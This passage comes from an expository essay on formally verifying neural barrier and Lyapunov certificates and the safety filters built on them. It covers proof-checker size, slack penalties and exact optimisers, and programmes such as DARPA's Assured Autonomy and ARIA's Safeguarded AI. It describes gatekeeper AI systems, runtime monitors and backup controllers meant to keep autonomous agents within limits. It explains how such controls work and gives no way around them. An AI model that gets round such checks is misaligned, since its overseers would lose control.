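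The comparison is weakest when it comes to checking. A colouring can be checked by looking at each edge of the graph once, but checking a neural Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, and the programs that do it are large and have had bugs. The network alone is therefore not a witness in McConnell and colleagues' sense. A better candidate is the network together with the list of boxes that passed. That list has five entries in the running example, but about three million for the cart-pole that Vertovec and colleagues certified.

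Few verifiers write out such a proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports only a handful of attempts and describes proof size as an obstacle. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's proof checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect it too. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first checker for neural network proofs that is itself proved correct. It adds that newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees are about to face the same lack of checkable proofs.

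Ordinary software is further along. The Linux kernel lets users load small programs into it once a built-in verifier approves them. *Keel* (2026) is a proof checker that runs inside the kernel, so a program can come with its own proof when the built-in verifier isn't enough. Its developers used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to write proofs that its logic is sound, that Keel doesn't leak memory, and that it runs in linear time. The proof assistant Lean checks every proof, so users don't have to trust the AI systems.

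### The case that the split remains

No entry in the row of proved statements shows that the core does its job well. The vancomycin theorem would also hold for a network that gave every patient almost no drug and left the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, because their aim was to show that a trained network can meet the safety condition.

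A proved barrier can constrain the core very little. With the barrier $1.19-|x|$, the filter never intervenes while $|x|$ is below 0.884, so the core's actions are unrestricted in the inner 74% of the envelope. Staying within the envelope also doesn't ensure that the core does its task correctly, since a drone could do so and still film the wrong house.

Enforcing the condition can also stop the system from finishing its task. Dawson and colleagues describe a filter that always enforces a barrier condition and relaxes a Lyapunov condition when the two conflict. The system can then get stuck at a point where no safe direction leads closer to the goal.

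The proof is also only as good as its model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper that argues for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, give a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a guarantee for $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a drone that takes 20 steps per second and a model that is wrong once in 10,000 steps, that is only about 30% for a ten-minute flight. (This is a lower limit, since many model errors do no harm.)

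These points are correct for all three columns, but they also apply to hand-written parts. A proof about the Boeing 747's control laws doesn't establish that the crew is flying to the right airport. Any component, trained or hand-written, can have one proved property and many unproved ones.

The argument is also weaker for Lyapunov functions than for barriers. If the whole task is to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, a closed-loop certificate proves that the controller completes the task from every state in the envelope. Only its speed and energy use remain unproved.

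The table best supports the view that a proved neural envelope moves the line between verified wrapper and unverified core, provided that "checked" always means checked for a particular property against a particular model. The main practical difficulty is that the analogy requires smaller checkers than those now available.

### Does it matter that nobody can read the network?

An engineer can see which states are inside the envelope $|x|\le0.9$ by reading the formula. Nobody can do this with a barrier with 66,000 weights, which seems a good reason to keep networks out of the verified part.

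Dalrymple and colleagues answer that people only have to understand the program that checks the proof, not the system or the proof itself. That program can be a few hundred lines long. McConnell and colleagues add that a simple checker isn't enough, because the user must also understand why a valid witness proves the answer. Barrier certificates pass this test, because the argument that no path can cross the surface $h=0$ outwards is short and doesn't depend on the formula for $h$. The user also doesn't need to know how the witness was found.

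Hand-derived and polynomial envelopes are often unreadable too. A polynomial of degree four in twelve variables can have 1,820 coefficients.

This reply settles whether engineers can know that an envelope is valid, but they also use formulas for other purposes, such as updating the envelope when the system changes. Suppose the motor in the running example weakens, limiting the control to 0.4. With the formula, an engineer can solve $x^3-x=0.4$ and find that the edge has moved from about 1.19 to 1.16. A network trained for the old motor needs new training and a new proof.

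Reading can also reveal a mistake in the conditions, such as the vancomycin theorem's omission of leftover drug. Inspecting the network could not have revealed this mistake, because it is in the statement of the theorem. With a neural envelope, engineers can still read the equations, the starting states and the unsafe set, which is probably a better use of their time than reading the envelope's formula.

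### What a filter depends on at every step

At every step, a neural filter depends on its network to supply the right value and slopes and on an optimiser to find a control in time.

Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, name two problems with general-purpose optimisers. These optimisers stop when a numerical criterion is met, so the number of steps isn't known in advance. And when one fails to return a control, it is unclear whether no safe control exists or the optimiser just didn't find one. If none exists, the envelope or the model is wrong, but if the optimiser missed one, a different method might still find it.

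Autenrieb and colleagues treat the case of one barrier and separate limits on each motor, where an exact solution is available. The barrier condition then has the form $a\cdot u\ge b$, where $a$ and $b$ come from the barrier's value and slopes and from the equations of motion. The best control for motor $i$ is

$$u_i(\lambda)=u_{\text{nom},i}+\lambda\,\frac{a_i}{w_i},\qquad\text{cut off at the motor's limits},$$

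where $w_i$ is the weight on changes to that motor and $\lambda\ge0$ is a single number for all motors. As $\lambda$ rises, $a\cdot u$ rises in straight segments, and the slope changes only where a motor reaches one of its limits or moves away from it. A program can therefore go from one such point to the next until $a\cdot u$ equals $b$. With two possible points per motor, the number of steps has a fixed maximum.

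Suppose two motors have limits of ±0.5 and equal weights of 1, the core outputs zero for both, and $a=(1,2)$. If $b=1.4$, the second motor reaches its limit at $\lambda=0.25$, where $a\cdot u$ is 1.25. After that only the first motor changes, and the condition holds at $\lambda=0.4$ with the control $(0.4,\,0.5)$. If $b=1.6$, no solution exists, because $a\cdot u$ is only 1.5 with both motors at full power.

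The filter can also check each result from its optimiser, as the user of a certifying algorithm checks the program's output. A few multiplications show whether the returned control $u$ satisfies $a\cdot u\ge b$ and respects the limits. Autenrieb and colleagues combine their method with verified floating-point evaluation, which gives one of three results: the command satisfies the constraints, no command can, or the arithmetic is too imprecise to decide. The optimiser then no longer belongs to the trusted base, but the barrier network still does because $a$ and $b$ depend on it.

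Many filters enforce the barrier condition less strictly than this. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, the filter may violate the condition by some amount, called slack, in return for a penalty, so the optimiser has a solution even when the condition can't be met. But slack can undo the guarantee that a valid proof provides. In the running example with the barrier $1.19-|x|$, let the penalty for a slack of $r$ be $100\,r^2$. When the core pushes outwards as hard as it can, the slack reaches about 0.01 near the edge, which is enough to carry the state past the point of no return at 1.1915. With a penalty of $1000\,r^2$, the state stops at 1.191, just inside. The barrier is valid in both cases, so the safety of this filter depends on the penalty weight, which the proof doesn't cover.

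Other filters put an unverified learned part inside the wrapper. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) offers a trained approximation of its filter for computers too slow to run the exact version, but the formal guarantee applies only to the exact version.

Even with an exact filter, there may be no safe control when the safety conditions conflict with the motors' limits. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to prove in advance that a safe control exists throughout a region. Proving a neural control barrier function valid gives the same assurance for one barrier, but not automatically for several at once.

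### How research programmes have drawn the line

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, kept the split in its Assured Autonomy programme. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), the programme's opening presentation, distinguished ordinary evidence from "conditional evidence" about learned components, which has to be paired with monitors and guards during operation. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page describes the goal as continual assurance, in which engineers give a provisional assurance at design time, then monitor and update it as the system and its surroundings change. Neema's illustrative targets rose from 20 dimensions with one or two learned components to 100 dimensions with four to six. Proved neural envelopes for single machines are still far below the higher target.

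The programme's first results combined proofs with monitors. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that HRL Laboratories produced computer-checked safety proofs for mathematical models of learned components. One of the verified components sorted laser-scanner points into ground and obstacles on an off-road military vehicle. HRL also developed a monitor that measures how far the real system deviates from the model. Other teams' tools steered a small test aircraft from Boeing around an obstacle during taxiing and stopped it when something obscured the camera.

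Dalrymple and colleagues apply the guarantee to the whole system. Their framework combines a *world model* that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that provides a guarantee relative to both. The framework does not restrict how the core is produced, and the core may even be uninterpretable.

A neural envelope fits this framework easily, with the equations of motion as the world model and the unsafe set as the specification. A full proof reaches level 9 on the paper's 0-to-10 scale for verifiers. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read, but Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs. On their 0-to-7 scale for specifications, an unsafe set for a drone would be at about level 3, which covers hand-written rules about limited properties.

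One of their examples, an autonomous car, resembles a neural fallback. The car satisfies a full set of driving rules in specified scenarios, and a backup system maintains a smaller set of rules everywhere else.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to put the framework into practice. The first thesis of its £59 million programme, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that keeps an autonomous agent within agreed limits. Adapted frontier models would help to write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. If the main controller failed verification, a backup policy with stronger guarantees would take over. The thesis lists barrier certificates and supermartingales among the useful kinds of proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme then funded a project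 by Mirco Giacobbe, a co-author of the circuit-checking work, on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about behaviour over time. It also funded Alessandro Abate, one of the developers of FOSSIL, to work on the formal certification of AI agents.

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand of the programme meant to develop machine learning for gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected and that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without special funding. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs.

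Ammann's revised thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) also drops the first version's political goal, a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The change is based on the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement, and the thesis reports no technical test that a gatekeeper passed or failed. The technical idea remains on a smaller scale, and one possible application is certifying the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller.

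Neural certificates are prominent in the new thesis. Ammann argues that AI does the hard work of finding a certificate while the checker stays small and trusted, and that checking a certificate takes far less work than finding one. The evidence on this is mixed. The final check took a small part of the total time for Yarbrough and colleagues' robot arm, but checking took longer than training for nearly all of Giacobbe and colleagues' circuit tasks.

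Ammann expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them as proof search scales up, so the programme funds tools that help people audit both. It also keeps a monitor that checks during operation whether new observations still fit the model.
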